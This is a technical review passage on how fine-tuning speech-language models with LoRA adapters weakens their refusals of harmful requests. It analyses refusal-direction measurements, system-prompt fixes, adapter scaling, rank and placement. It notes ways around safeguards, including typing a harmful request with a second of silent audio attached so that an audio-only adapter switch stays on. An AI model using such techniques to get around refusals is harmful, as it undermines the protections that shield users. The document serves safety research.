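Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model feeds sound to its backbone. They argue that Audio Flamingo 3's projector compresses audio into a narrow region far from the text on which the backbone learned to refuse. Training on audio would then erode refusals in that region, while training on text would not. Qwen2.5-Omni, they say, passes Whisper's output to the backbone unchanged, so audio and text overlap and both kinds of training disturb the same refusals. They conclude that safety degrades most along the pathway that safety training covered least.

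The rule fits Audio Flamingo 3 but not Qwen2.5-Omni. Safety training covered text better than any other pathway, yet training on text did the most damage to Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals. Roh and colleagues explain this by saying that text training acts directly on the space in which the model learned to refuse. That explanation is close to the opposite of their rule. With only two models, almost any difference between them would fit the pattern. Audio Flamingo 3 was also trained at a learning rate five times lower, which may be part of why its refusals held up under text training.

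### Measuring the refusal signal

To find out what changes inside the models, Roh and colleagues measured how strongly the backbone's hidden states point towards refusal. The method has five steps:

1. Give the untuned model the 520 spoken AdvBench requests and sort them into those it refused and those it answered.
2. For each request x, record h(x), the hidden state at the last input position, in each of the backbone's 28 layers. The model chooses the first word of its reply from this position.
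3. In each layer, subtract the average state for answered requests from the average state for refused ones. The result, d, is the refusal direction, and dividing it by its length gives a unit vector d̂.
4. Multiply each hidden state by d̂ and average over all requests.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 4 with the tuned model, using the old d̂.

In symbols, for one layer:

d = mean of h(x) over refused requests − mean of h(x) over answered requests

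refusal signal = (1/520) · Σ h(x) · d̂, with d̂ = d/‖d‖

Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (9, 12) for refused requests and (6, 8) for answered ones. Then d is (3, 4), its length is 5, and d̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A typical refused request has a signal of 9 × 0.6 + 12 × 0.8 = 15, and a typical answered one has 6 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 10. If tuning moved the refused requests from 15 to about 10, the model would be treating them much like requests it answers.

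In both untuned models the signal rises steeply between layers 20 and 26, near the end of the backbone, and this is also where it collapses after tuning. The approximate values at layer 26 are:

| Model | Training | Refusal signal | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | None | 186 | 7.69% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Recordings, smallest subset | 34 | 20.19% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Recordings, largest subset | 8 | 32.12% |
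| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 310 | 0.19% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Recordings, smallest subset | 37 | 9.42% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Transcripts, smallest subset | 42 | 16.35% |

For Audio Flamingo 3, text tuning on the smallest subset left the signal near its original strength, consistent with the low rate of 2.12%. In this model, the signal and the behaviour change together. Roh and colleagues conclude that tuning on harmless data selectively suppresses a refusal mechanism in the late layers.

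The signal is a poor predictor of how many harmful answers a model gives. Audio-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni lost 88% of its signal but gave harmful answers to fewer than one request in ten. Audio Flamingo 3's signal fell to 8, about 4% of the original, but the model gave harmful answers to only about a third of requests. Roh and colleagues write that text tuning suppresses the signal in Qwen2.5-Omni more deeply than audio tuning does. This is true on the second-smallest subset, where text tuning nearly eliminated the signal. On the smallest subset, however, the text-tuned model kept slightly more signal than the audio-tuned model (42 against 37) and gave more harmful answers.

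A signal of zero has no special meaning. In the two-number example, answered requests have a signal of 10. Roh and colleagues nevertheless interpret a signal near zero as a sign that the refusal mechanism is inactive. The natural reference point would be the average signal of the requests that the untuned model answered, which they don't report.

The refusal direction d is poorly supported for Qwen2.5-Omni because the model answered only one of 520 requests. This makes d the difference between the average of 519 hidden states and a single hidden state, so anything unusual about that one request, such as its topic or length, becomes part of the "refusal" direction. Roh and colleagues acknowledge the small number but say the direction still separates tuned models with different harmful compliance rates. A stronger check would be to build a direction the same way from a randomly chosen refused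 request and see whether that signal collapses too. For Audio Flamingo 3 they use 21 answered requests, which is a better basis. However, 21 of 520 is 4.04%, and they report a rate of 7.69% for the same model, which would require 40 answered requests.

### Whether the late layers decide

A signal can be readable in a layer even if the model doesn't use it there. In September, Foo and Lee (2026) tested this in five speech models, including Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. They computed a direction that separates harmful from harmless spoken requests, removed it from one layer at a time, and measured how much this reduced the model's tendency to open its reply with a refusal. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the effect was largest around layers 15 to 18 and about half as large at layer 26. Harmful and harmless requests were almost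 perfectly distinguishable at layer 8, but removing the direction there had hardly any effect.

These results make it less likely that refusals are decided mainly in layers 20 to 26. The fall that Roh and colleagues saw there may result from a change several layers earlier. Layer 26 is also close to the output, where the hidden state largely reflects the word the model is about to write. A model that has learned to open with a fact instead of "I'm sorry" would therefore have a different state there, whatever caused the change. The two studies measure different things, though. Foo and Lee tested untuned models, and their direction contrasts harmful with harmless requests instead of refused with answered ones.

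Another of their findings supports Roh and colleagues' starting assumption. A direction computed from typed requests, using only the text backbone of Qwen2.5-Omni, worked almost as well on spoken requests as one computed from speech. Removing the directions they tested at the point where audio enters the backbone had little effect in any of the five models. This fits the view that a speech model refuses spoken requests using mechanisms inherited from text training. It also suggests why an adapter in the backbone can weaken those refusals even when the audio encoder is unchanged.

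Roh and colleagues also claim that speech models lose refusals differently from text models. Since the encoder is frozen, they argue, a tuned speech model still detects harmful content and only stops refusing it, whereas tuning a text model overwrites both detection and refusal. But a frozen encoder guarantees only that the sound reaches the backbone in the same form, and Foo and Lee's results place the difference that matters for refusal in the backbone, which tuning does change. Text models also seem to behave the way Roh and colleagues consider special to audio. According to *DataShield* (2026), a study of text models, harmless tuning leaves the perception of harm intact and makes the models more compliant in general. If that is right, findings on text models transfer to speech models better than Roh and colleagues suggest.

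### A system prompt brings refusals back

The best evidence that tuned models keep the ability to refuse comes from a simple test. Roh and colleagues placed a short written instruction before the conversation, telling the model to refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests and to explain why. They changed no weights. The harmful compliance rates of three tuned models fell as follows:

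| Model | AdvBench, without the instruction | AdvBench, with it | Second set, without it | Second set, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 65.58% | 0.00% | 17.78% | 0.43% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.42% | 0.00% | 21.41% | 5.86% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.09% | 0.58% | 24.92% | 5.92% |

An instruction of a few sentences can't teach a model what counts as dangerous, so the tuned model must still be able to recognise most of these requests and decline them. Tuning on harmless data therefore seems to suppress refusals without erasing them. SALMONN's instruction following seems to have been suppressed in the same way, since it came back after twelve training steps.

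Alternatively, the instruction may produce new refusals instead of uncovering the old ones. Kimi-Audio's rate on the second set was 14.16% before any tuning, so the tuned model with the instruction was far safer than the original. Qwen2.5-Omni was less safe with tuning and the instruction than it was originally, at 5.92% against 3.41%. The test shows that the tuned models can refuse when told to, but their refusals remain weakened when a user leaves out the instruction.

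Roh and colleagues also don't report how the instructed models handled harmless questions, and a model that declined everything would have scored 0.00% as well. Each model had a tuned version with a higher rate than the one compared (87.12% for Kimi-Audio, 32.12% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 37.69% for Qwen2.5-Omni), although they describe the compared versions as having the highest rates. It is unknown whether the instruction would work on those worse versions. The labels are also unreliable, since the description of the Audio Flamingo 3 version belongs to a run with a rate of 2.88%, while the 24.42% in the comparison comes from a different run.

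### A second round of tuning

All of these rates come from finished speech models, which had either kept their refusals through the first round of speech training or regained them. Their later tuning used a few thousand recordings and a connector that already worked, whereas SALMONN's adapter was trained on millions of examples together with a connector that started out untrained.

The difference could raise or lower harmful compliance. The first step involves far more training, which gives refusals more opportunity to erode. But a model that learns mainly to transcribe may write harmful requests down instead of answering them, which would keep its harmful compliance rate low. Roh and colleagues used question answering, which trains a model to give the speaker what they ask for, and this may be why harmful compliance rose so clearly in their models.

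Comparing finished models gives some idea of what happens in the first step. Foo and Lee found that Qwen2.5-Omni refused all of their harmful spoken requests and Audio Flamingo 3 only 68%, although the two have the same text backbone. The gap must come from what the builders did after choosing the backbone, whether through the connector, the audio training or added safety data. The 68% is much lower than one would expect from the 7.69% harmful compliance rate, probably in part because a reply can fail to refuse without being harmful. DeSTA2.5, a speech model whose builders kept the backbone frozen, refused 87%. The speech model LLaMA-Omni refused almost nothing, and Foo and Lee dropped it from the study. They did not measure how often the original text models refused the same requests, so the size of the loss in the first step is unknown even for these models.

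Nobody appears to have repeated the tuning experiment as of early October 2026. Foo and Lee cite it but tuned no models. A replication with several seeds per condition and several human voices would show whether the largest increases are typical. Measuring the text backbone's refusal rate before its first speech training and after each later stage would separate the loss caused by building a speech model from the loss caused by tuning it afterwards.

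## Turning the adapter down or switching it off

Weakening a speech model's adapter after training can show which abilities it suppresses, because those abilities should then come back. Tang and colleagues tried this on SALMONN's storytelling and question answering, and *Speech-IFEval* includes a similar test of instruction following. Neither test covers refusals. Some developers switch the adapter off whenever a request contains no audio, which protects refusals of typed requests but not of spoken ones.

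### Between the adapted and the original weights

If s stands for the scaling factor, each adapted matrix in the backbone is

W(s) = W + s · BA

Tang and colleagues trained SALMONN with s = 4. Setting s to 0 restores Vicuna's original weights, and values in between give a mixture of the original and adapted weights. For example, if training changed one number in W from 0.50 to 0.58, that number is 0.54 at s = 2 and 0.51 at s = 0.5. Lowering s shrinks the change to every adapted number in the same proportion, so the weights move in a straight line back to their original values.

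A model's behaviour can change much more abruptly than its weights. Suppose that at s = 4 a transcript of a spoken question is 10 times as probable as an answer to it, and that at s = 0 the answer is 10 times as probable as the transcript. If the log odds change linearly with s, the two replies are equally probable at s = 2. A model that always writes the more probable reply would then transcribe the question at s = 2.1 and answer it at s = 1.9. The switch would come at other values of s for other questions, and refusals need not return at the same value as answers.

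The connector, a Q-Former, keeps its trained weights at every value of s. At s = 0, SALMONN processes a typed request exactly as Vicuna does, but with a spoken request, Vicuna receives vectors that the Q-Former learned to produce for an adapted version of Vicuna.

### SALMONN at half strength

Tang and colleagues lowered the factor in the version of SALMONN that had not yet gone through activation tuning, the short final stage that taught it to stop transcribing everything. They measured two trained tasks, transcription and phone recognition, and three untrained ones: answering spoken questions, writing stories about sounds, and answering questions from background noise. At a factor of around 2.0, half the trained value, the model suddenly became able to do the untrained tasks. It also got considerably worse at the trained ones, so they did not adopt a weaker adapter as the fix.

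They say the result proves that the adapter contains the bias towards text that closely matches the audio. Since nothing else changed, the adapter must at least contribute to the bias. But the Q-Former may contribute too, and a less altered Vicuna may be better at overriding the bias. The change also looks sudden partly because of the scoring. A story under 50 words counts as a failure, so if stories grew gradually longer as the factor fell, the ability would still seem to appear all at once.

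### Following instructions at four strengths

*Speech-IFEval* reports results at several adapter strengths. Each test item pairs a recording with a written instruction that restricts the form of the reply. For example, a model might have to transcribe a recording in capital letters only, answer in JSON (a structured data format), describe a sound using the word "spicy", or reason step by step. A program checks most of these requirements, and GPT-4o judges the step-by-step reasoning. A wrong transcript in capital letters still passes. The instruction-following rate, or IFrate, is the average pass rate over three groups of items: questions with fixed answers, creative writing and step-by-step reasoning.

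To find out how much a speech model has lost, the test also needs a score for its text backbone, which can't process sound. Three separate speech models therefore convert each recording into text, with a transcript and labels for the speaker's gender and emotion, such as "How are you (Gender: Male, Emotion: Happy)". The backbone receives this text with the same instruction. The forgetting rate compares the two scores:

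forgetting rate = (IFrate of speech model − IFrate of backbone) / IFrate of backbone

SALMONN followed 36.89% of the instructions, compared with 74.07% for its backbone, Vicuna-13B. This is a drop of 37.18 percentage points, or 50.20% relative to the backbone.

The researchers then lowered SALMONN's α from its trained value of 32. Dividing 32 by the rank of 8 gives 4, which confirms that the 4.0 in SALMONN's paper is α/r. The word error and gender recognition rates below are for plain instructions that don't require a particular form.

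| α | Scaling factor | IFrate | Forgetting rate | Word error rate | Gender recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (as trained) | 4 | 36.89% | −50.20% | 2.64% | 72.5% |
| 16 | 2 | 64.26% | −13.24% | 4.87% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 68.06% | −8.12% | 11.07% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.125 | 65.86% | −11.08% | 13.42% | 0.0% |

Halving the adapter's strength recovered about three quarters of the lost instruction following, but it nearly doubled the word error rate and cut gender recognition from 72.5% to 14.5%. Accuracy on one task, a broader set of questions about speech, rose from 32.13% to 38.74% at half strength, then fell to 30.33% at the weakest setting.

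A model that guessed between male and female would be right about half the time, so the gender score of 0.0% suggests that SALMONN had probably stopped giving either label. It still had some of the ability, since accuracy at the weakest setting was 33% when the instruction also specified a format. In the replies that scored 0.0%, SALMONN may have described the recording or said that it couldn't tell the speaker's gender. The second would be a kind of refusal that returned as the adapter weakened, but *Speech-IFEval* doesn't report the replies.

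### The loss that remains

At α = 1 the adapter has one thirty-second of its trained strength, yet SALMONN still scores 8 points below Vicuna. Reducing α from 4 to 1 cut the adapter's remaining strength by three quarters, and the IFrate fell slightly instead of rising. The fall may be chance, but the last two rows give no sign that the score would reach Vicuna's if α were zero. Most of the remaining loss therefore probably has a cause outside the adapter.

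The most likely cause is again the input, since Vicuna read text and SALMONN's backbone read the Q-Former's vectors. The largest remaining gap was in step-by-step reasoning, where SALMONN scored 59.0% at α = 1 and Vicuna scored 71.5%. A backbone that has to work out speech from unfamiliar vectors might well reason less clearly about what was said.

The connector can also cause problems without an adapter. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes Phi-4-Multimodal, a speech and vision model whose speech training began without one. For 50,000 steps, Microsoft trained only the audio encoder and a small connector on transcription, with the text backbone frozen. Afterwards the model could only transcribe. The backbone had lost none of its ability to follow instructions, but the audio vectors apparently led it to write transcripts whatever the instruction. Spoken requests might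 fail to trigger refusals for the same reason, and in that case turning the adapter down would not bring the refusals back.

### Why instruction following is only a proxy for refusals

A backbone that recovers its instruction following may also recover its refusals, but following a harmful instruction means not refusing it. A model that did everything its users asked would score 100% on *Speech-IFEval* and never refuse. A rise in IFrate could therefore come with more refusals, more harmful answers, or both.

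Measurements on SALMONN show how much these can differ. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the model the 520 harmful AdvBench requests as text and as synthesised speech in six emotional tones, in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*. They counted replies that contained no typical refusal phrase, and had GPT-4o judge separately which replies were harmful. The spoken rates are averages over the six tones.

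| Model | Input | No refusal phrase | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-7B | Typed | 19.81% | 23.65% |
| SALMONN-7B | Spoken | 86.95% | 28.12% |
| SALMONN-13B | Typed | 30.38% | 48.46% |
| SALMONN-13B | Spoken | 75.19% | 73.55% |

The 7B model refused about 80% of the typed requests and 13% of the spoken ones, as measured by the phrase count. Its rate of harmful answers hardly rose, because about 59% of its replies to spoken requests were neither refusals nor harmful. Turning the adapter down could change these replies into refusals or into useful answers to harmful requests, and the IFrate can't be used to predict which.

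The 13B model lost fewer refusals than the 7B model when the requests were spoken, but its harmful answers rose by 25 points. When the requests were typed, it gave more harmful answers than replies without a refusal phrase, so at least 18% of its replies contained a refusal phrase and were still harmful.

These figures also cast some doubt on the view that SALMONN had few refusals to lose, since both versions at least began to decline most typed AdvBench requests. SALMONN doesn't switch its adapter on or off depending on the input, so the adapter was presumably at full strength for both typed and spoken requests. The adapter might weaken refusals more when it processes audio vectors than when it processes text, or the audio vectors themselves might weaken them. Repeating the comparison with a weaker adapter would help distinguish these explanations.

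### Adapters that run only when there is audio

Two companies have built speech models in which the adapter is off for text. IBM's Granite-speech 3.3 has adapters of rank 64 on the query and value matrices of every attention layer. Saon and colleagues trained them together with the Q-Former for 660,000 steps. The software turns on the adapters, the encoder and the connector only if a prompt contains both an audio marker and an audio file.

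Granite-speech also handles spoken questions in two passes. It first transcribes the speech with the adapter on. An application can then send the transcript back as a typed prompt, which the original text model answers with the adapter off. The model would therefore refuse a harmful spoken request just as it would a typed one, provided that the transcript is accurate. This method requires a second round of text generation and loses everything the transcript leaves out, such as the speaker's tone. Saon and colleagues' safety test, in which the model repeated harmful written instructions that came with audio, covered only the first pass, so it provides little evidence about refusals in the second.

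The same method would work with SALMONN or any other speech model with a separate adapter. A developer could transcribe with the adapter at full strength, where the word error rate is 2.64%, and answer with it at a factor of zero, which leaves the backbone unchanged. This avoids the compromise in the *Speech-IFEval* results, but the model then does no more than a transcription program followed by a text model.

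Phi-4-Multimodal uses one pass and a far larger adapter. Microsoft kept its backbone frozen, a text model called Phi-4-Mini with 3.8 billion parameters. The speech adapter has rank 320 and covers all the attention and feed-forward layers. Its 460 million parameters are about 12% as many as the backbone's, compared with about 0.05% for SALMONN's adapter. A second adapter handles images, and the software chooses between them by the type of input. Microsoft says performance on pure text therefore stays unchanged.

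Unlike Granite-speech, Phi-4-Multimodal answers spoken questions directly with its adapter on, so it also has to refuse harmful requests with the adapter on. Microsoft therefore converted its text safety data into synthetic speech and included it in the adapter's training. Microsoft acknowledges that this data contained only voices and that the company did not train the model against attacks designed for audio.

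Microsoft then had GPT-4o hold conversations designed to draw out harmful content and judge the replies. Phi-4-Multimodal gave harmful replies to 3.25% of spoken prompts and 4% of typed ones, so a model with a large adapter can still have a low rate of harmful answers. But Microsoft didn't test a version without the spoken safety data, so we don't know how much that data contributed. Microsoft also doesn't report a refusal rate for spoken requests.

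The typed results are puzzling. With the adapter off, Phi-4-Multimodal should behave exactly like Phi-4-Mini, but the scores differ:

| Typed prompts | Phi-4-Mini | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 3.75% | 4% |
| Harmful replies to prompts with known jailbreaks | 1.25% | 2.25% |
| Refusals of harmful prompts (XSTest) | 93.5% | 92% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful (XSTest) | 20.8% | 26.4% |

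Microsoft does not explain the differences. For the first two rows, GPT-4o may have written different prompts for each model. XSTest is a fixed list of prompts, so the 5.6-point gap in the last row needs another explanation, such as random sampling, different system prompts, or an adapter that was not fully off. Anyone with both models could test this by giving them the same prompts and always taking the most probable token. If the adapter is fully off, the replies should match word for word, apart from rounding effects.

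### What the switch guarantees

When a prompt contains only text, switching the adapter off guarantees that the backbone refuses exactly what it refused before speech training, because it has its original weights and the same input. Safety tests cannot guarantee this, and it holds whatever the adapter's rank, placement or training time. The developer doesn't need to know which refusals the adapter would have damaged.

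The guarantee ends when the prompt includes audio, and the user controls that. Someone could type a harmful request and attach a second of silence, and the adapted backbone would then process the typed words. Granite-speech just repeated such requests, but its adapter had learned only to transcribe and translate. A model whose adapter had learned to answer questions might respond differently. The design in *BLSP-KD*, which applies the adapter only to speech tokens, would reduce this risk because the original weights would still process the typed words.

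Switching also doesn't protect refusals of spoken requests, since the adapter is always on for them. The evidence for leaving the adapter out entirely is encouraging but not conclusive. DeSTA2.5-Audio, which has a frozen backbone, refused about 97% of both typed and spoken requests in tests by Feng and colleagues. Foo and Lee found a lower rate for other spoken requests. Even so, audio vectors can trigger an unmodified backbone's refusals, at least if the builders train the connector suitably.

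Some refusals apply only to speech, so a speech model cannot inherit them from its text backbone. Microsoft tested whether Phi-4-Multimodal would guess a speaker's religion, medical conditions or other sensitive attributes from their voice. The model did so for 27% of test prompts, and a system prompt reduced this to 0.4%. Freezing or restoring the backbone preserves only what it learned from text, so developers have to add these refusals separately.

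A switch can also depend on how risky the input appears. *AEGIS* (2026) describes adapters that add refusals to audio models and run only when a detector flags the input as risky. Over 18 combinations of model and benchmark, the method cut the average rate of unsafe replies from 17.9% to 0.4%, and to 2.6% when the training data excluded the benchmark under test. In a comparison of variants, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose by 5.3 percentage points with the detector and by 21.9 points when the adapters were always on. A developer could combine the two kinds of switch, using one adapter for speech and another that restores refusals for risky requests. The detector would then have to recognise harmful speech reliably, because any request it missed would run with the speech adapter on and the refusal adapter off.

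### The missing test

No published study seems to have measured refusals at several scaling factors in a speech model. Roh and colleagues trained every adapter with a factor of 2 and reported no results at lower factors. A similar gap exists for text models. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) reports results for a safety adapter only at a weight of 0.5, though it recommends trying five weights from 0.1 to 1.0.

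The test would need no training. SALMONN-13B is a reasonable subject because its adapter is separate and the model declines many typed requests, though a speech model with a safer backbone would have more refusals to recover. A researcher could scale the adapter by 0, 0.125, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which would fill the gaps between *Speech-IFEval*'s four settings and include the original backbone (0). At each factor, the model would receive the 520 AdvBench requests as text, as text with a silent recording, and as speech. The full test would produce 10,920 replies.

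Each reply should be classed as a refusal, a harmful answer, or something else, such as a transcript. Matching replies against a list of refusal phrases is too fragile. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* reports that one text model's apparent attack success rate fell from 0.702 to 0.102 once typographic apostrophes were accounted for. A judge model that reads the whole reply would avoid this mistake and also catch replies that apologise first and then comply.

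The researcher could also record how strongly the model favours opening with a refusal, which might change gradually even while the replies stay the same. They would still need to read the replies, because Foo and Lee found that shifting this preference does not always change what a model writes.

The test should also include harmless requests, since a weaker adapter might make the model refuse more of everything. *AOR-Bench* (2026) introduces a benchmark for refusals of harmless requests in audio models. In one of its examples, the words sound dangerous but the background noise shows that the speaker is responding to an emergency. Measuring transcription accuracy at each factor would show how much speech ability the model loses as it regains refusals.

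At a factor of zero, the typed requests would give Vicuna's own refusal rate. If refusals of spoken requests rose towards that rate as the factor fell, the adapter would be the main cause of the lost refusals. If they stayed low even at zero, the connector and its vectors would be the cause, and changing the adapter's strength, rank or placement could not fully restore refusals. Harmful answers might rise along with refusals, in which case a developer would have to compare the two increases before deciding whether the weaker adapter was safer.

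## Adapter rank and placement

A developer can lower an adapter's scaling factor after training, but has to choose its rank and placement beforehand. A low rank restricts how the adapter can change the backbone. Work on text models suggests that this protects refusals only weakly, because refusals appear to depend on very few directions and a rank-1 adapter can already change one. Placement probably matters too, but most experiments on it either added refusals to a model or trained the whole backbone.

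### Directions and size

An adapter's rank limits how many directions its correction to the weights can use, but not the size of that correction. A matrix's singular values measure its strength along a set of perpendicular directions, so the number of nonzero singular values is the number of directions it uses.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the rank and size of the weight changes in text models trained to refuse. At adapter ranks from 4 to 20, the number of non-negligible singular values equalled the adapter's rank. In most layers, the low-rank adapter changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did, as measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries).

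The direction of a change can matter more than its rank, as a small example shows. The example reuses the invented two-number hidden states from the explanation of the refusal signal, where the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the signal was about 15 for refused requests and about 10 for answered ones. Suppose a layer receives the input x = (1, 2) from a harmful request and turns it into (9, 12), which has a signal of 15. A rank-1 adapter with a scaling factor of 1 consists of a row a and a column b, and adds b · (a · x) to the layer's output. If a is (1, 2), then a · x = 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

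- With b = (0.8, −0.6), the adapter adds (4, −3) and the output becomes (13, 9). The signal is 13 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.8 = 15, as before.
- With b = (−0.6, −0.8), the adapter adds (−3, −4) and the output becomes (6, 8). The signal is 6 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 10, which is typical of requests that the model answers.

Both corrections have rank 1 and the same Frobenius norm, about 2.24, so no limit on rank or norm could allow one and exclude the other. Doubling the scaling factor would leave the first signal at 15 and lower the second to 5.

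The row a determines which inputs the adapter affects. If a were (2, −1), a · x would be 0 and the adapter would have no effect on this request. Speech training fits a to the vectors that recordings produce. Harmful and harmless recordings have much in common, such as the sound of a voice and the chat format around it, so the adapter probably also affects harmful speech that was absent from its training data. It may affect typed text less, which would help explain why SALMONN refused far more typed requests than spoken ones in the tests by Feng and colleagues.

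A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, and later layers can amplify or undo a change. Refusals may also depend on several directions. But limiting an adapter to rank 8 is enough to protect refusals only if they depend on many more than eight directions.

### How harmless training reaches the refusal directions

If training moved the weights at random, refusals would be fairly safe. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate that if d of a model's n directions are sensitive, the expected share of a random change's squared length that falls in those directions is d/n. With 10 sensitive directions out of a million, that is one part in 100,000.

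Training on harmless data weakens refusals, so its changes can't be random in this sense. Springer and colleagues argue that the first steps avoid the sensitive directions, but that the curvature of the training loss then bends the path towards them. Their proof assumes that safe behaviour is concentrated in a few sharply curved directions, that the initial training gradient lies almost entirely outside them, and that curvature links the new task to them. Only measurement can show whether speech training meets these conditions.

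In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) explain the first steps differently. They assume that harmless prompts also activate some of the weights that respond most to harmful ones, and prove that the training gradient then overlaps with those weights from the start, so no bending is needed.

The disagreement matters for prevention. If the overlap exists from the first step and stays in the same place, a developer can compute the sensitive directions once and keep the adapter out of them, as Li and colleagues' method does. If the training path bends toward those directions later, a single computation at the start will miss some of the damage, which is how Springer and colleagues explain the failure of several existing defences. Measuring the overlap after the first step and at intervals during speech training would help decide between the two explanations.

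### Rank 1 was enough to add refusals

Two studies varied the rank while training text models to refuse more often. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) started with models that reason well but answer many harmful requests. They trained these models on harmful requests paired with refusals and measured safety and reasoning ability after each epoch. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 adapter gave the best combination of safety and reasoning when reasoning was measured with a mathematics test, and close to the best when it was measured with a science test.

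Full fine-tuning on the same kind of data also made the models safe but lowered their reasoning scores. It changed the weights in far more directions, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman measure with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with two equal singular values has a stable rank of 2, and one with singular values of 3 and 1 has a stable rank of (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.1. After full fine-tuning, the stable rank of the change was between about 40 and 100 in most layers, even though rank 1 was enough to produce the refusals.

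Mou and colleagues trained adapters, usually of rank 8, on 4,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the harmful compliance rate fell from 40.05% to 7.80% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 18.30% to 0.45% for Llama-3.1-8B. General ability hardly changed. Varying the rank had only a slight effect, though very large ranks weakened the safety gain and very small ones reduced general ability a little more. Speech developers also use Qwen2.5-7B, as the text backbone of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni.

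Both studies added refusals, whereas speech training may remove them, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman explicitly warn against confusing the two situations. Still, exactly cancelling a rank-1 correction takes only another rank-1 correction, so even a rank-1 adapter could remove refusals added this way. This doesn't show that training on harmless recordings would find that change, or that refusals from long safety training are as easy to cancel as those from brief training with an adapter.

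Xue and Mirzasoleiman's mathematical analysis offers another hint. They study a linear model that has learned a base task and then trains on a new one with LoRA. When the rank is at least as high as the new task needs, the loss on the base task is at most about

C · (r − r_new) / D

Here r is the adapter's rank, r_new is the rank the new task needs, D is the stable rank of the base task, and C is a constant that sets the scale of the loss. In their application, the base task is reasoning, which plausibly has a high D, and the new task is refusing.

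In speech training, refusing is instead the ability to preserve. Suppose the adapter has seven more directions than the speech task needs. If D is 100, the loss is at most 7% of C. If D is 1.2, the limit is 583% of C, which is no protection. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's simulations with D at 1.2, no rank did well on both tasks. So if refusals depend on only one or two directions, spare rank should hurt them much more than it hurts an ability such as reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman don't draw this conclusion, and their analysis assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular directions, which is doubtful for speech instructions and refusals.

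### Rank after harmless training

The clearest comparison of adapter ranks after harmless training comes from image generators. *SPQR* (2025) used adapters of rank 4, 8 and 16 to tune generators with built-in safety measures on harmless pairs of text and images. Higher ranks led to a greater loss of safety. The safety measures keep a generator from drawing unsafe images, often by erasing a concept or steering the prompt. A chat model's refusal works differently, so the result supports a trend but is weak evidence of its size in a speech model.

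In text models, Li and colleagues studied internal features rather than replies. They trained a simple classifier at each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat to separate harmful requests with safe replies from harmless exchanges, then tuned the model with LoRA at different ranks and applied the old classifiers. Accuracy dropped by more than 10% at every layer. Low-rank training clearly altered the features that go with safe replies. But the old classifiers can also fail when the features have only moved and the model can still distinguish the two groups, so the drop doesn't measure how many refusals the model lost.

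*Donors and Recipients* (2025) covers a wider range of ranks, from 8 to 128, in three instruction-tuned text models. It studies the side effects of tuning on ordinary tasks, and its harm rate appears to count cases where a test score fell, so it is evidence about forgetting rather than refusals. On the trained task in other languages, the harm rate was 5.6% at rank 16 and 16.1% at rank 64, while the average gain rose only from 0.94 to 1.53. On other tasks, the gains levelled off at ranks of about 32 to 64, but the harm kept growing. If refusals behave like these other abilities, raising the rank beyond what the speech task needs would cause the model to lose refusals.

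*Donors and Recipients* set α to twice the rank in that comparison, which kept the adapter's scaling factor, α/r, at 2 throughout. Raising the rank while keeping α the same also weakens the adapter. With α at 16, for example, going from rank 8 to rank 128 cuts the factor from 2 to 0.125.

An adapter with a high rank and a small scaling factor can still make a model's responses more harmful. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tuned three text models for one epoch on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, with a rank of 128 and α of 16. The models' average harmfulness scores rose substantially, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. Dividing α by a large rank is therefore no safeguard if the adapter can learn larger weights to compensate. The result doesn't show whether rank 8 would have been safer, because all three models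 used the same rank.

The speech models discussed so far have adapters of rank 8 to 320, but they also differ in their training data and in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of rank. That would require training one speech model on one set of recordings at several ranks, with the same scaling factor throughout and several random seeds at each rank.

### From two matrices per layer to all of them

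Each layer of a Llama-type backbone has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention uses four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. The feed-forward part processes each position separately and uses three, called gate, up and down. The table gives the number of adapter parameters per layer at rank 8 for a backbone the size of Vicuna-13B, whose feed-forward part is 13,824 wide.

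| Placement | Matrices per layer | Trained numbers per layer | Speech models with this placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and value | 2 | 163,840 | SALMONN, Granite-speech |
| All attention and feed-forward | 7 | 782,336 | Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio as tuned by Roh and colleagues, Phi-4-Multimodal |

Roh and colleagues describe a third placement, "all linear layers", for Qwen2.5-Omni. In this type of backbone, the linear layers inside each block are the same seven matrices, so this placement probably differs little in practice from the second row.

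The narrow placement has about a fifth as many parameters as the wide one. It also affects the hidden state less directly, because the results of the query and value matrices first pass through the unchanged output matrix. An adapter on the output or down matrix writes to the hidden state directly.

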